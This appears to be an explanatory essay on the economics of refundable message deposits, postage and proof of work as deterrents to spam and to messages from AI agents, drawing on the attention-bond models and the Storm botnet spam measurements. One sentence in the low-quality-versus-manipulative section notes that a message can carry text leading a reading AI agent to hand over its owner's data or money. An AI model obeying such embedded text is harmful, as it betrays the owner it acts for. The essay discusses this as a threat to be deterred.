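# Can deposits on messages deter low-quality or manipulative traffic from AI agents?

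## What a deposit on a message is, and what it is meant to stop

Sending an electronic message costs almost nothing, but reading it takes the recipient's attention. A message deposit is one proposal for correcting this imbalance. The sender puts down money to have a message read, gets it back if the message proves acceptable, and loses it if not. Economists and computer scientists developed the idea for email between 1992 and 2006, but hardly anyone adopted it. The idea has returned with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that act for an owner, the person or organisation whose money they spend. These agents can write to people and to each other at almost no cost.

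Deposits on messages are meant to address an old problem. Dwork and Naor (1992) open *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* by recounting that one of them returned from a short vacation to 241 messages. They blamed the low cost of sending, particularly the ease of sending one message to many people. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, describe the problem in economic terms. Senders know what a message is worth to them, but recipients can learn its value to themselves only by reading it, which uses up their attention. Since senders don't bear that loss, it makes sense for them to send whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost of transmission, which for email is close to zero.

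Junk messages are a problem for machine readers too, even though machines don't get bored or tired. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* that messages are easy to deliver to a language-model agent, but the agent's capacity to read them is scarce. Every message it reads uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes and that providers usually bill for. Each message also takes up room in the model's context, the limited stretch of text it can use at one time, so a new message pushes out something already there.

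### One message, three kinds of charge

Most of these schemes try to put a price on first contacts, such as a catering company writing to offer weekday lunches to an office manager it has never dealt with. Dwork and Naor's scheme already let each user keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail would arrive without any check, so friends and relatives could ignore the system.

Under postage, the caterer pays a nonrefundable charge, say one cent, before the message goes out. The charge is the same whether the manager is delighted or irritated by the offer. Loder and colleagues model postage as a flat tax paid to a central authority. The weakness they identify is that the authority can know how valuable messages tend to be, but not how valuable a particular message is. Whether the authority keeps the money or shares it among recipients is a separate choice.

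Under proof of work, the caterer's machine must solve a puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check, then attach the solution to the email. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor describe the rule that a sender the recipient doesn't know must prove effort made for that recipient and that message alone. In their example the computation takes ten seconds, so one machine running around the clock can send 8,640 messages a day. That limit doesn't hinder a caterer with forty prospects, but it seriously hinders someone with forty million. The caterer uses a little electricity and machine time, but nobody receives a payment, so there is nothing to refund.

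Under a deposit, the caterer sets aside a sum, D. After the manager receives and reads the email, an adjudicator, whoever has the power to rule, decides whether the caterer gets D back. In *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008) describe an arrangement they call bonded senders, in which an intermediary holds the money and the sender forfeits it if the recipient objects to the email. In Loder and colleagues' version, the attention bond, the recipient sets the amount, makes the ruling and keeps any forfeited money. In both arrangements, a caterer whose message is welcome loses only the use of D for a while.

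| | Postage | Proof of work | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender gives up | A small sum of money | Computing time and electricity | A sum of money, conditionally |
| When the cost falls | Before delivery | Before delivery | After reading, if at all |
| Who gains from the payment | The operator or an authority, sometimes recipients | Nobody | The recipient or an intermediary, if the sender forfeits |
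| What comes back to the sender | Nothing | Nothing | All of D, if the message is acceptable |

The third column differs from the other two mainly in timing. Postage and proof of work are imposed before anyone has read the message, so they fall equally on the caterer and the swindler. How much of a deposit the sender loses is decided only after the message is judged. Two senders can put up the same D and end up paying very different amounts, and each has a fair idea beforehand of how much they will pay, because they know what their message contains. Joseph and Thevaranjan criticize postage for this reason, saying it makes no use of the fact that email is interactive and the recipient can respond.

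That advantage requires more administration. Someone has to hold the money, and someone has to rule on each message and report the ruling to the holder. Proof of work requires none of this, and postage only requires someone to collect the payment. But a deposit scheme can avoid the "obvious definitional problems" that partly led Dwork and Naor to dismiss legislation against unsolicited messages, because the adjudicator can judge each message without a general definition of junk.

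### From computation to money

Dwork and Naor rejected ordinary usage fees because they did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp, and they doubted that the true cost of carrying email, even with a profit added, would deter anyone. They proposed instead that the sender compute what they called a pricing function. It had to be moderately hard to compute and easy to check, and computing it many times could not reduce the work needed each time. The last condition is aimed at bulk senders. Their simplest candidate was extracting a square root modulo a large prime (finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by the prime). With a prime of 1,024 bits, the length they suggested, the best known methods need about a thousand multiplications to find the root, while the recipient can verify it with one.

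This would also have stopped bulk mail that people want, such as a conference's call for papers. Dwork and Naor therefore allowed a secret shortcut for computing the function with little work. A pricing authority and its agents would hold the shortcut and use it for senders who paid a fee. Dwork and Naor noted that the authority could give the fee to the recipients, since its purpose was to discourage junk mail, not to cover costs. The first proposal thus included a payment from sender to reader, as a side arrangement.

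*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a scheme that needs neither the authority nor the secret. Back had proposed it in May 1997, unaware of Dwork and Naor's work. To make a hashcash stamp, the sender's program writes a short line of text containing the recipient's address, the date, a random string and a counter. It runs the line through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The program keeps changing the counter and rerunning the function until the result begins with enough zeros, which makes the line a valid stamp. The recipient's program runs the hash function once, counts the zeros, confirms that the address is the recipient's and the date is recent, and checks the stamp against a list of those already used.

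According to the manual page for Debian's *hashcash*, a program that makes and checks these stamps, the default stamp requires 20 zero bits, which takes about a million attempts on average, and expires after 28 days. Each further bit doubles the sender's work and leaves the recipient's unchanged. A 24-bit stamp took about 25 seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, a fast desktop processor of the time, so the default stamp would have taken about a second and a half. Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* disputes that the scheme would succeed, but explains its appeal: a person whose computer is mostly idle has plenty of processing time to spare, while even a spammer has a limited amount.

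Making senders solve a computational puzzle compensates nobody, whichever puzzle is used, so by the mid-2000s several authors had gone back to money. Loder and colleagues list transferable email stamps, the sale of "interrupt rights" by the people callers want to interrupt, and a protocol that answers a stranger's message with a demand for payment. Their own attention bond belongs to this group. Money can go to the reader whose time the message took, and readers can ask for more or less depending on how busy they are. But it also brings the complications of payments, which the proponents of hashcash had been glad to avoid.

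### The traffic in late 2026

The email proposals were meant to stop an operator from sending the same text to millions of addresses. AI agents have changed what a stranger's message looks like. In *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox* (One Foot Tsunami, November 2026), the blogger Paul Kafasis complained of dozens of worthless emails a day, pitching AI-built software, lines of credit, catering and dumpsters. This is one person's inbox, and Kafasis infers AI's role from how the messages look. The more useful observation is that a fairly long, well-written email used to be worth a look because somebody had taken trouble over it. Good prose was in effect an informal proof of work, and a language model now produces it in seconds.

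Better writing can make messages more of a burden to the reader. *When the Senders Are Machines* (Kgomo) discusses pitches that agents on a platform called iLands sent to software makers. Kgomo notes that an irrelevant offer is easy to reject, but a plausible criticism of one's own product takes some thought to dismiss. If many senders can write such criticism, each message may deserve a moment's attention even though the recipient doesn't have time to consider them all.

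Agents also write to other agents to negotiate meeting times, find partners for a task and pass on requests, and there may be nobody watching these exchanges. Evidence on such traffic under load comes mostly from simulations. Sreedhar and colleagues built artificial societies of up to 16,000 agents and tested several rules, including one that moves messages with a refundable deposit to the front of the queue.

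The newest development is personal agents with both an email account and a means of payment. Meta released one, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026) says it can send emails, sell a car and book travel by itself. Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that it can fill out forms and negotiate for its owner. OpenAI's equivalents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through a user's connected accounts. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had made them available on a cheaper subscription tier.

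To post a deposit, a sender must be able to pay when it sends the message, and these products can do so without interrupting their owners if they have access to the owners' accounts. They may also produce much of the traffic that deposits would have to sort. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises, among other uses, helping an owner start a small business and continuing to look for leads as it grows. If an agent then writes to those leads, each one gets a message from a stranger. The owner has done nothing disreputable, and some recipients may welcome the message.

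### Low-quality and manipulative messages

There are at least two kinds of unwanted message, and a deposit may deter one but not the other. A low-quality message, such as a catering offer sent to an office that has a canteen, wastes the reader's attention and is easy to recognise as worthless once read. A manipulative message is meant to make the reader act against their own interest, often without noticing. A familiar example is phishing, in which the sender poses as a bank or an employer to obtain a password. If the reader is an AI agent, the message may contain text that leads the agent to hand over its owner's data or money.

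The economic literature on email tends to treat low-quality and manipulative messages as one category. In a table of example messages, Loder and colleagues group untargeted advertisements, market research, phishing attacks and viruses together as messages that benefit the sender but that the recipient would rather not receive. This grouping is right about who gains and who loses, but their model also assumes that the recipient knows, after reading a message, what it was worth. That assumption is harmless for a bad advertisement, but it fails exactly when a phishing email succeeds, because a person who believes the message came from their bank has no reason to take the deposit.

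Many real messages are hard to classify as low-quality or manipulative. Kafasis received an email from a stranger called Alexander, who asked for a voluntary wedding gift, invited him to the wedding, and supplied a code for paying in cryptocurrency. Kafasis laughed at it, but for some time could not decide whether it was a foolish request from a real person or a lie. He concluded it was a lie when he checked a calendar and found that the wedding was on a Tuesday. Because Kafasis saw the email as low-quality, Alexander would have lost any deposit on it, but a reader who was manipulated into sending money would probably have let him have the deposit back.

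A price on delivery can even reduce one kind of message while increasing the other. In 2006, Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk mailers a premium for direct access to inboxes. Marshall Van Alstyne, one of the inventors of the attention bond, said in BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks* that the plan would fairly certainly reduce mail intended to deceive or cheat, but he thought it would increase unsolicited commercial email. His forecast was about a fee, not a deposit, but it is a reason not to treat success with one kind of message as evidence about the other.

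The question is whether any deposit D would deter the senders recipients don't want, but not the others, when the senders are AI agents spending their owners' money. We have to ask this separately for messages that only waste attention and messages meant to mislead.

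## How a deposit changes the decision to send

### The sender's rule

Someone thinking of writing to a stranger can compare what the message is likely to bring in with what it will cost. Call the expected gain from one message g and the cost of sending it c. Without a deposit, the sender writes whenever g is greater than c. A deposit D adds two costs. The sender loses it with probability p, the forfeiture rate, so on average it costs pD per message. The sender also can't use the money for anything else until it comes back, which costs a further kD, where k is the holding cost as a fraction of the deposit. The sender therefore writes if

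g > c + (p + k)D

*An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004), the conference paper that preceded their 2006 article, gives this rule without the holding cost. We can drop c, since it is close to zero for email and for agents' messages. The sender then writes if D is below g/(p + k) and doesn't write if D is above it.

A useful deposit has to be too large for unwanted senders and small enough for wanted ones. If g₁ and p₁ describe the unwanted senders, and g₂ and p₂ the wanted ones, the workable range is

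g₁/(p₁ + k) < D < g₂/(p₂ + k)

This range is a simplified illustration and doesn't come from the literature. It assumes that unwanted senders are all alike, that wanted senders are all alike, and that nobody minds risk. It still shows when a deposit can't work. If we ignore the holding cost, the range exists only when g₁/g₂ is less than p₁/p₂. For example, if unwanted senders earn ten times as much per message as wanted senders, a deposit can work only if they lose it more than ten times as often.

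Postage is the special case in which every sender always loses the money, so p is 1. The range then shrinks to g₁ < D < g₂, so postage works only if unwanted senders gain less from a message than wanted ones do.

Here are four imaginary senders, with a holding cost close to zero:

| Sender | Gain per message | Forfeiture rate | Postage that stops them | Deposit that stops them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
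| Junk sender | 1 cent | 60% | Above 1 cent | Above 1.7 cents |
| Caterer with a relevant offer | 50 cents | 3% | Above 50 cents | Above about $16.70 |
| Choir announcing a concert | 0.5 cents | 3% | Above 0.5 cents | Above about 17 cents |
| Manipulator | $5 | 10% | Above $5 | Above $50 |

A two-cent stamp would stop the junk sender and leave the caterer in business, so a deposit isn't strictly necessary for these two, just cheaper for the caterer, who loses an average of 0.06 cents per message on a two-cent deposit. Deposits are most useful for protecting wanted senders who have little to gain, such as the choir. The choir earns less per message than the junk sender, so any stamp that stops the junk also stops the choir, whereas a five-cent deposit easily separates them.

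Only a deposit above $50 would stop the manipulator, but the caterer stops writing at about $16.70, so no deposit can stop the manipulator without also stopping the caterer. This is because the manipulator gains ten times as much as the caterer but loses the deposit only a little over three times as often. A deposit could stop the manipulator alone if recipients caught more than 30% of manipulative messages. If they caught 40%, for example, a $13 deposit would stop the manipulator, and the caterer would still write. The choir would not, because $13 is more than it will risk. To keep every wanted sender, a single deposit for everyone can't exceed what the most cautious of them will risk.

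There is some evidence that senders respond to prices. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraut and others on email stamps, in which people who had to pay sent fewer messages and chose them more carefully. A charge per message reduced traffic more than a flat fee for access. But recipients did not take postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

### How often senders lose, and how long they wait

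The 60% in the table may be far too high. *Stopping Outgoing Spam* (Goodman and Rounthwaite, 2004) looks at how email providers such as Hotmail could stop spammers from opening accounts. In its simplest case, opening an account costs C and the provider closes it at the first complaint. If each message draws a complaint with probability p, a spammer sends an average of 1/p messages per account, so each message costs Cp. This is the pD in the sender's rule, with the cost of an account, C, in place of the deposit, D.

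Using figures from MSN TV, an email service for televisions, Goodman and Rounthwaite estimated that only one spam message in 800 or 900 drew a complaint, which they rounded to one in 1,000. At that rate, the junk sender in the table would accept a deposit of almost $10. Those readers earned nothing by complaining, whereas under an attention bond the reader gets the money, so we should expect a higher rate, but we can't tell from these figures how much higher. The assumed one-cent gain is also high for a junk sender, since Goodman and Rounthwaite found reports of costs and profits of only a few thousandths to a few hundredths of a cent per message.

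The holding cost matters most to senders who rarely forfeit their deposits. If a sender borrows the deposit at 12% a year and gets it back after a month, k is about 1%. That lowers the caterer's limit from $16.70 to $12.50 and hardly changes the junk sender's limit of 1.7 cents. But if junk senders forfeited only one deposit in 1,000, the same 1% would lower their limit from $10 to 91 cents, and nearly all of the deterrence would come from tying up money. Honest senders bear that cost too, whatever the reader thinks of their messages, so a deposit that is rarely forfeited and slowly repaid acts much like postage.

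*Refundable Deposits* (2026), a paper on using deposits to sustain cooperation in repeated games, shows that if people value money more now than later, it is best to collect deposits as late as the incentives allow. A message deposit can't arrive later than the message, because a sender whose message had already been read might not pay. The remaining way to shorten the time the deposit is held is to rule on the message and refund quickly. AI agents may be faster at this than people. In Goodman and Rounthwaite's survey of Hotmail users, the average person took more than two days to classify a message, while an agent that handles its messages as they arrive could do so within seconds.

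### Bringing in the reader

The sender's rule determines who writes, but to work out whether anyone is better off we also need the recipient's side, which Loder and colleagues modelled in 2006. A message is worth s to the sender (the g used above) and r to the recipient. Sending costs c and reading costs c′. The sender knows s in advance, but the recipient learns r only by reading.

Messages fall into four kinds, depending on whether the sender and the reader benefit. Some benefit both, such as a note from a long-lost friend or news of a sale on something the reader wants. Others would benefit the reader but go unsent because the sender gains too little to justify the effort. Loder and colleagues' examples are expert advice and custom news. A few benefit neither side and are sent by accident, as when an employee tells the boss what they really think. The rest, including junk and fraud, benefit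 the sender but leave the reader worse off.

A message adds to total welfare if the sum of the two net values, s − c and r − c′, is positive. Some unwanted messages pass this test. If the caterer gains 50 cents from a message that wastes 10 cents' worth of the office manager's time, together they are 40 cents better off, and the manager would gladly read it for 20 cents. Filters and bonds differ mainly in how they treat messages like this one.

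Loder and colleagues compared four arrangements:

- Under open access, every sender with s greater than c writes.
- Under a flat tax t, senders need s to be greater than c + t, whatever the message is worth to the reader.
- A perfect filter costs nothing, makes no mistakes and deletes every message with r below c′. If it lets through a fraction η of messages, a sender has to send 1/η of them to get one delivered, so only those with s greater than c/η bother. The recipient loses a few welcome messages this way, because the senders have given up.
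- Under an attention bond, the recipient announces D in advance. The sender expects to pay b = pD and writes if s is greater than c + b. The recipient receives b on average, so even an irritating message may leave them ahead.

For their first results, Loder and colleagues assume that the recipient always keeps the bond (p = 1), which makes the bond a tax that the recipient sets and collects. Refunds matter only once there are different types of sender.

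### What the reader charges and what would be best

Loder and colleagues next assume that values of s and r are spread evenly over their ranges, with no connection between them. Two abbreviations make the results easier to read. Let S be the largest net gain that any sender can make, after the cost of sending. Let R be the average net value of a message to the recipient, after the cost of reading, which is negative if the average message is a nuisance. The expected payment that is best for the recipient is

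b⁺ = (S − R)/2

or half the difference between the best-placed sender's gain and the average message's value to the reader. The logic is that of a monopolist setting a price. A higher bond brings in more from each sender who still writes, but fewer of them do. To collect this payment while keeping only some of the bonds, the recipient has to ask for a larger one: D is b⁺/p.

The payment that is best for senders and recipients together is

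b* = −R

which is simply the average harm that a message does to its reader. Senders' gains do not enter into it. Someone who has to pay for the average harm will write only if their own gain is larger, which is what we want. If the average message is welcome, b* is negative and the sender should receive a subsidy.

An example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that sending is free and that senders' gains run evenly from zero to $1. After the cost of reading, the message's value to the recipient runs evenly from a loss of $1 to a gain of 20 cents, so the average is a loss of 40 cents. The formulas then give the following results, in cents per message that somebody might want to send:

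| Arrangement | Share of messages read | Recipient's gain | Senders' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 100% | −40 | 50 | 10 |
| Perfect filter | 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Bond chosen by the recipient (70 cents) | 30% | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Bond or tax that is best overall (40 cents) | 60% | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The last row assumes that recipients get the proceeds of the tax. The recipient's preferred bond lets in only half as many messages as the bond that is best overall. When values are evenly spread, this ratio holds for any numbers that make both bonds positive. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients' greed can price out worthwhile messages, and that a government tax would do better in this respect.

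The loss can cancel the benefit of having a bond. If the average harm in the example were 20 cents, the recipient would ask for 60 cents, and total welfare would be 24 cents, compared with 30 cents under open access. In this version of the model, a bond chosen by the recipient improves on open access only if the average harm is at least a third of the best-placed sender's gain. That may well be true for an inbox full of junk, but it may not be for one that gets a fair number of useful inquiries.

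Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, also conclude that people who set a price on their own attention charge too much, because they give too little weight to what senders would gain. A monopoly gatekeeper, such as a telephone company that sells access to its customers, may instead let in too many messages, because it ignores the customers' annoyance. In their model, total welfare is higher with the gatekeeper when the nuisance is moderate, and higher with personal prices when it is slight or very large. Their prices are nonrefundable fees, but the same choice arises with agents, because a company that hosts millions of them could set one deposit for all or let each owner choose.

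### Can a bond beat a perfect filter?

In the table, the recipient gets 9 cents from the bond and only 1.7 cents from a perfect filter. The filter removes every message the recipient doesn't want, but it can't collect any money. The bond lets in some of those messages and charges enough to make up for them.

To state the general condition, let V be the net value to the recipient of the best possible message. Let F be the largest gain a sender can make under the filter, after paying for the messages it deletes. The recipient does at least as well with the bond if

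((S + R)/2)² ≥ ½ηFV

The left side measures what the recipient can get by sharing in the senders' gains, and the right side measures the value of the good messages that the filter lets through. (Loder and colleagues' printed statement has b⁺ squared on the left, but their proof leads to the expression given here.) A bond works best when senders have a lot to gain and a filter would have to delete almost everything.

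The bond does worse than the filter when the senders' gains are too small to outweigh the harm. If the average message did as much harm as the best-placed sender could gain, S + R would be zero. The recipient's preferred bond would then keep everyone out, while the filter would still let in the occasional good message. In their 2004 paper, Loder and colleagues also warn against bonds where most of the mail is welcome. People who run a sales department or an anonymous tip line don't want to make it harder for strangers to contact them.

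The comparison with a filter matters more now than it did in 2006, when Loder and colleagues wrote that computers "barely understand natural language" and their perfect filter was purely a theoretical benchmark. Language models have made it much easier to build a filter that can interpret messages. Such a filter still uses tokens on every message, though, and a sender who knows about it can write messages to get past it. A bond leaves most of the sorting to the senders.

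In the 2006 model, a recipient can also put up money to attract messages that would otherwise be too much trouble to send, such as specialist advice. Loder and colleagues show that this option increases total welfare. A filter has no equivalent, since it can only remove messages already sent.

### When worse senders pay more

So far everyone has paid the same. The case for a refundable deposit depends on the recipient treating senders differently after reading their messages. Loder and colleagues therefore add several types of sender. The recipient must ask all of them for the same D, but can keep it more often from some types than from others. For each type, the recipient's best forfeiture rate is

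p = (S − R)/(2D)

with S and R now measured for that type alone. Multiplying by D shows that each type pays on average exactly what the recipient would have charged it if no other type existed.

Now take a good type, whose messages readers like more on average, and a bad type. The bad type pays more if and only if

R(good) − R(bad) > S(good) − S(bad)

The difference between the two types in the value of their messages to the reader must be larger than the difference in the most a sender of each type can gain. This condition always holds if the maximum gain is the same for both types.

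The condition can fail when recipients try to maximise their income. Suppose a caterer gains at most 50 cents from a message and a junk sender at most one cent. An income-maximising manager will keep the caterer's deposit more often than the junk sender's, unless the average catering offer is worth at least 49 cents more to the manager than the average piece of junk. Loder and colleagues note that self-interested recipients may exploit senders with a lot to gain, but suggest that concern for their reputation, among other things, may restrain them. The forfeiture rates of 3% and 60% that made deposits look so effective therefore assume that recipients decide whether to keep a deposit by judging the message, not by maximising their income.

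The manipulator can gain more than the caterer and does more harm, so the manipulator pays more under the formula, but only if the reader notices the manipulation.

### Taxes when readers have different tastes

People disagree about what is junk. The last version of Loder and colleagues' model has two kinds of sender, say wine merchants and chess clubs, and some readers who like only one kind. Under open access, both kinds write to everybody. A tax can improve matters only if it drives one kind out of the market, because a smaller tax just transfers money. The kind it drives out must also be the one that does less good overall. If that is the wine merchants but they earn more per message, the tax removes the chess clubs first. The sender's rule implies the same limit for postage.

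Under attention bonds, wine lovers and chess players can ask for different amounts, so senders can tell from the size of the bond who is interested. If everyone is honest, senders write only to people who want to hear from them, and no arrangement could do better. But a chess player might ask for the wine lovers' amount to collect deposits from wine merchants. Even so, Loder and colleagues prove that a flat tax never produces more total welfare than bonds, except when the readers who favour the senders it would drive out are willing to give up those senders' messages anyway.

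Joseph and Thevaranjan reach a similar conclusion with a separate model of marketing email. They find that, compared with postage, bonds let marketers in more product categories take part and give each marketer more profit, while still resulting in less unwanted mail. They also find that only the bond system can sustain itself without regulation.

Both comparisons are about marketers, who usually earn something only if the reader is interested. In Loder and colleagues' version, a sender gains nothing from writing to the wrong person. This fits a wine merchant who writes to a teetotaller, but not a fraudster, whose gain depends on whether the reader falls for the fraud.

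### The assumptions behind the results

Assuming that s and r are evenly spread and independent simplifies the algebra but isn't very realistic. When a seller profits only from satisfied buyers, s and r tend to rise together, so even a crude price removes mostly bad messages. When senders profit at the reader's expense, s rises as r falls, and a price removes the messages that are more useful to readers. Anderson and de Palma call this "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the saying that bad money drives out good. In their example, one class of sender earns more and another is more useful to readers. Readers can't tell the messages apart before opening them, so both classes have the same chance of being read. The high earners keep sending until the useful senders can no longer cover their costs.

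Manipulation is an extreme case of this. A deposit can correct for it only if forfeiture rises faster than the sender's gain, which is also a condition for the workable range. Sreedhar and colleagues similarly note that an agent's stake shows its willingness to pay, not whether its request is useful.

The assumption that senders know what their message is worth has wider support. In *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, Van Zandt (2004) argues for surcharges because they shift screening to senders, who know what the messages contain. The discussion-paper version adds that when communication is cheap, making it more expensive benefits most receivers, but not all. However, the rule for deposits requires senders to know p as well as g. A caterer knows what an order is worth but can only guess how an unfamiliar office manager will react. An AI agent may have better data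 if it has written to thousands of similar offices, but worse data if its owner has given it a vague goal and a budget.

This uncertainty deters senders who dislike risk. The caterer's limit of $16.70 comes from weighing a likely gain of 50 cents against a 3% chance of losing the deposit. Few small businesses would accept that bet, and forty such deposits would tie up $668. Loder and colleagues concede in the 2004 paper that some cautious senders will not write, even when the reader would have liked the message. In practice, the largest workable deposit must be well below the formula's figure, and lower still for senders with little money.

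The sender also has to trust that the refund will follow the stated rules. In *Refundable Deposits*, the players need no outside enforcement, but the intermediary holding their money must be able to commit to a refund rule. An attention bond includes no such commitment, because the recipient decides each case as they like. If senders come to expect arbitrary rulings, honest and dishonest senders will expect similar values of p, and the deposit will again work like postage.

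Finally, the scheme proposed by Loder and colleagues requires identities that are hard to steal, though new ones may be easy to create. A spammer can't avoid the deposit by changing names, because each new name requires a new deposit. But someone who can pose as an existing contact doesn't need to post a deposit, because only strangers have to.

### Charging only strangers

Loder and colleagues apply the bond to first contacts because a recipient who has read a message knows something about the sender and can add that person to a list of people who may write for free. In the 2004 paper, they suggest filling the list automatically with everyone the recipient has written to, and perhaps with people a known contact copies into a message.

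Charging only first contacts limits the damage that a badly chosen price can do. A tax on every message distorts 1/α times as many messages as a bond on first contacts does, where α is the share of messages that are first contacts. If one message in twenty is a first contact, the tax distorts twenty times as many. A tax authority could exempt messages between acquaintances only if it knew who knows whom, which would be a serious loss of privacy, but a recipient already knows who their own acquaintances are. A recipient who charged postage instead of requiring a deposit could exempt them too.

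The distinction also explains why people keep an email address when most strangers' messages waste their time. In the model, the recipient accepts a loss on first contacts because a few lead to years of useful correspondence. A sender's gain from a first message also includes what they expect to gain from later ones, so a caterer who hopes for weekly orders can risk a larger deposit than one who expects a single order.

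Goodman and Rounthwaite calculated that a charge can keep much of its deterrent effect even if it stops early. In their example, a provider asks users to solve a puzzle, which takes about two cents' worth of labour, for every 100 messages. If the puzzles continue for the life of the account, a spammer pays 0.02 cents per message. If they stop after the first 1,000 messages, the spammer still pays 0.012 cents per message, because complaints keep closing accounts and each new account starts with puzzles again. An ordinary user who sends 10,000 messages over the life of an account then pays only 0.002 cents per message.

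Exempting a list of known senders from deposits works if bad senders reveal themselves early. Junk senders do, because their first message is already junk. But a patient manipulator could send something pleasant, get the deposit back and join the list, then send the harmful message without a deposit. For such a sender, g is the profit from the whole deception, while the forfeiture rate depends only on the harmless first message. Recipients could reduce this danger by requiring a new deposit whenever a known sender asks for money or confidential information, but they would lose some of the saving from the list.

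Agents may also have fewer acquaintances to exempt. An office manager hears from the same colleagues and suppliers every week, but an agent looking for partners among thousands of others, as in Sreedhar and colleagues' simulations, writes mostly to agents it has never dealt with. For that traffic α is close to one, so a deposit required only of strangers would apply to almost everyone.

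## What unwanted messages earn

A deposit stops a sender only if its expected cost exceeds g, the sender's expected gain from one message. Spammers don't publish their financial accounts, so for a long time estimates of g were little better than guesses. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) quote one expert's claim that spam from a single network was making "millions and millions of dollars every day", and they took over part of that network to find out.

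### What the Storm botnet's spam brought in

A botnet is a large group of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely. In the Storm botnet, a few master servers gave the orders, worker machines sent the spam, and proxy machines passed orders to the workers and delivery reports back to the master servers. Any infected computer that outside computers could reach became a proxy, so the researchers infected eight virtual machines of their own and waited for workers to connect.

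Each order contained a message template, a list of addresses and a list of web links to insert. The researchers replaced these links with links to websites they had built as the orders passed through their proxies. People received the same spam they would have received anyway, but anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the advertised site.

The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Visitors to the copy could fill a shopping cart, but got an error page when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale, after excluding the automated crawlers that security companies use to inspect suspicious links. In 26 days in March and April 2008 they recorded the following:

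| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

All but one of the 28 shoppers wanted "male-enhancement" products, and their carts totaled $2,731.88, or about 0.0008 cents per message sent. Postage of one cent per message would have been more than 1,200 times that revenue. A 2008 post on CircleID, an internet policy website, suggested that a charge of a hundredth of a cent would be enough, which is still about 13 times the revenue. The post went on to reject the idea because hijacked machines send most spam.

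The sender's gain was smaller than the revenue. Merchants who sell through spam typically pay the spammer a commission of 40–50%. Hiring someone else's botnet cost a little under $80 per million messages, or 0.008 cents each, which is ten times what the messages brought in. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves instead of renting out the botnet, and that their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers. The eight proxies handled only about 1.5% of the network's traffic. Across the whole network, the campaign would have taken in about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million a year if it never paused, with half of that going to the pharmacy.

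Twenty-eight purchases is a small sample, and another campaign with the same underlying success rate could easily have produced 20 or 38 by chance. Kanich and colleagues also warn strongly against applying their rates to other kinds of spam. But even if the revenue per message were ten times higher than estimated, it would still be far below one cent.

A more serious complication is that one cent looks like an overwhelming deterrent only while spam filters stay on. Most of these messages never reached an inbox, because mail servers refused them or put them in junk folders. If paying for a stamp or deposit also got messages past the filters, each message would earn much more. The researchers couldn't estimate how many messages reached inboxes overall, but they added some test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. A commercial filter in their own department let through 0.131% of the pharmacy spam.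 If everyone had used such a filter, about 455,000 messages would have reached an inbox and each would have earned 0.6 cents, not far below the price of the stamp. The true earnings per delivered message were probably lower, because many smaller email domains seemed to have no effective defences and let in more spam.

### What spam costs everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide. They estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and would cost them much more if firms hadn't invested in filtering. So for every dollar that spam earns, other people lose about $100. If anything, this ratio is too low, because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue.

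Their revenue figure of $200 million a year fits the measurements from Storm reasonably well. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008. At that volume, spammers would earn about 0.0005 cents per message, compared with 0.0008 cents for Storm.

In Loder and colleagues' model, the charge that is best for everyone equals the average harm a message does to its reader. If the harm is a hundred times the revenue, hardly any of this spam would be worth sending under such a charge. A few readers would miss it. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that there is real demand for honest commercial spam, and the 28 shoppers do seem to have wanted something, though it took more than 80 million delivered messages to find them.

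If a sender keeps $50 from each sale and pays one cent per message, a campaign breaks even when one message in 5,000 leads to a purchase. Storm's pharmacy campaign made one sale per 12.4 million messages, so its sales rate would have had to be about 2,500 times higher to break even.

Advertisers who use paper mail pay for every item and can still profit by choosing recipients carefully. Kanich and colleagues cite a cost of 25 cents to $1 per item and an average response rate of 2.15%. At the lower price, each response costs about $12, which a seller of anything reasonably expensive can afford. Rao and Reiley caution that proposals to end spam may overlook how well spammers adapt. A price of one cent per message would end more or less random mailing to hundreds of millions of addresses, but senders could still mail a shorter list of people who are likely to buy or to believe a lie.

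### Why the average hides fraud

A charge removes the senders who earn least per message and leaves the others. Average earnings across all spam mostly reflect the cheapest bulk mail, so the average is little guide to who would remain.

Even within Storm, deception worked better than advertising. Two other campaigns sent fake greeting cards and April Fool's jokes to trick people into running a program that would add their computers to the botnet, though the researchers substituted a harmless program. One greeting card in 265,000 succeeded, about 47 times the pharmacy's success rate, as did one April Fool's message in 178,000, about 70 times the pharmacy's rate. If an infected computer was worth more than about $2 to Storm's operators, the greeting cards earned more per message than the pharmacy's advertisements.

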